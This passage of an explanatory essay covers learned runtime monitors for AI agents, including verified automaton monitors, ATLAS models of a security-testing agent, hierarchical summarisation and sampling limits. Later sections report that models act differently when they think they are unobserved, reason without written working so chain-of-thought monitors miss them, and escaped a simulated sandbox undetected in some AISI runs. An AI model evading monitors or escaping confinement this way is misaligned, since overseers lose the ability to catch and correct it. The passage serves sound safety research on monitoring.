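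A monitor on a small device may not have time to update a belief. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) replaces this update with a finite automaton, a small table that gives the next memory state for each reading. In the paper's example, a car may be on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road, and its sensor cannot distinguish the last two. After one icy reading, the probability that the car has left the road is 0.10, and after two in a row it is 0.59. If the threshold is 0.25 and there are at most three readings, the monitor only has to remember whether the last two were icy.

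To find such an automaton for a larger system, an algorithm proposes one and then searches the known model for a sequence on which the automaton gives the wrong answer. If it finds one, it corrects the automaton and searches again. If no such sequence exists, the automaton is correct for every sequence up to the chosen length. The largest tests covered about 10²² sequences. The search can be slow because the problem is coNP-complete, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist. Checking an automaton for the three-state car took 21 minutes for sequences of up to 25 readings.

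Van der Maas and Junges also tried testing each automaton on up to 100,000 random sequences, which takes less computation. In 6 of 38 cases, this accepted a monitor that missed alarms. The models were fairly small and had known probabilities. An AI agent has no known model to search, so random testing is usually the only option, and far fewer than 100,000 runs may be available.

### Learning the states from an agent's behaviour

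ProbGuard requires a person to choose the predicates. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) try instead to derive the states from recordings of an agent's runs. They studied an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain administrator access, and recorded 20 runs of up to 20 steps on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers.

ATLAS first uses a language model to sort the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories, such as "checks its privileges" and "finds a weakness". A learning algorithm then arranges the sequences of categories in a tree and merges points that tend to be followed by similar events. Two points with the same category can stay separate if different events tend to follow them. ATLAS can therefore recover some hidden history, whereas ProbGuard always treats two situations with the same predicates as the same state.

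For the two-block machine, an algorithm like this could in principle discover that the number of runs since the last repair matters, but it would need enough data. The chance of a fault is 0 on the first run after a repair and 0.02 on the second. If the data include only 20 second runs, there is a 67% chance that none of them has a fault, so the algorithm would probably merge the first and second runs into one state. One of the ATLAS models has 57 states learned from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state, so its probabilities must be rough.

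The learned models contain useful information. In one, an agent that had found a weakness exploited it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the models to guide a weaker language model one step at a time, which raised its success rate from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. But they have not yet tested ATLAS as a runtime monitor, and success in guiding an agent doesn't show that the model can predict rare failures. The categories are another source of error because the language model can assign a step to the wrong one. The learned chain treats each category as a fact about what happened, rather than as a noisy signal.

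Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, described in 2025, has levels of detail but no transition model. Anthropic designed it for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries into an overview of how somebody is using the agent. Reviewers can start with the overview and look at the details only where something seems wrong. The overview can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single interaction, such as clicking on advertisements thousands of times to generate fraudulent income.

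The summaries resemble a hierarchy of states, because each overview replaces many detailed records with a shorter description. But the method doesn't estimate how likely one summary is to follow another, so it has no transition error to measure and can't calculate the chance of future harm. A detail that the first summary leaves out is also missing from the overview. The method is better suited to finding patterns of misuse after the fact than to stopping a particular action in time.

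### Do test runs represent deployment?

Every learned monitor relies on the agent behaving in use as it did in the recordings, which may not hold. By default, ProbGuard's learning procedure samples tasks uniformly, but real users may request some tasks much more often than others. The driving models come from scenarios chosen because they led to violations, so they probably overestimate the risk of ordinary driving.

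The agent's policy also affects the monitor's estimates. If the machine's operator repairs it after every second run while the monitor is learning, the estimated probability of moving from OK to FAULT is 0.01. If a later operator waits for a fault before repairing it, the true average probability is 0.067. The machine is the same, but the monitor now underestimates the risk by a factor of almost seven. Likewise, the average errors of learned abstractions apply only to the policy that produced the data.

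AI agents add a further difficulty because they may recognise a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. The hidden state then includes whether the agent believes it is being observed. If it believes this in every recorded run, the recordings cannot show how it behaves when it doesn't, however many there are.

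In the stove example, suppose the agent returns to the kitchen less reliably when it thinks nobody is watching. Its chance of returning at each step falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and its chance of staying away rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Once it has left the kitchen, its true chance of staying safe is 0.42, but a monitor that learned from the test runs still reports 0.68. The sampling guarantee would not reveal the error, because the estimate is correct for the agent's behavior in the test runs.

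AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Many monitors of AI agents are themselves language models, which read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. When an agent reasons without writing it down, a monitor that relies on written reasoning can miss some of the states it is meant to detect.

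The same tests included a monitor that saw only actions. AISI asked models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do. The tests used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

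These figures measure how often a monitor fails when a model has been told to escape. The rate may differ for a model that decides to escape by itself, because it may choose different moments and methods. Recordings from actual use would be better evidence about ordinary behaviour, but serious failures should be rare in them. If one run in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, a developer would need about 30,000 recorded runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
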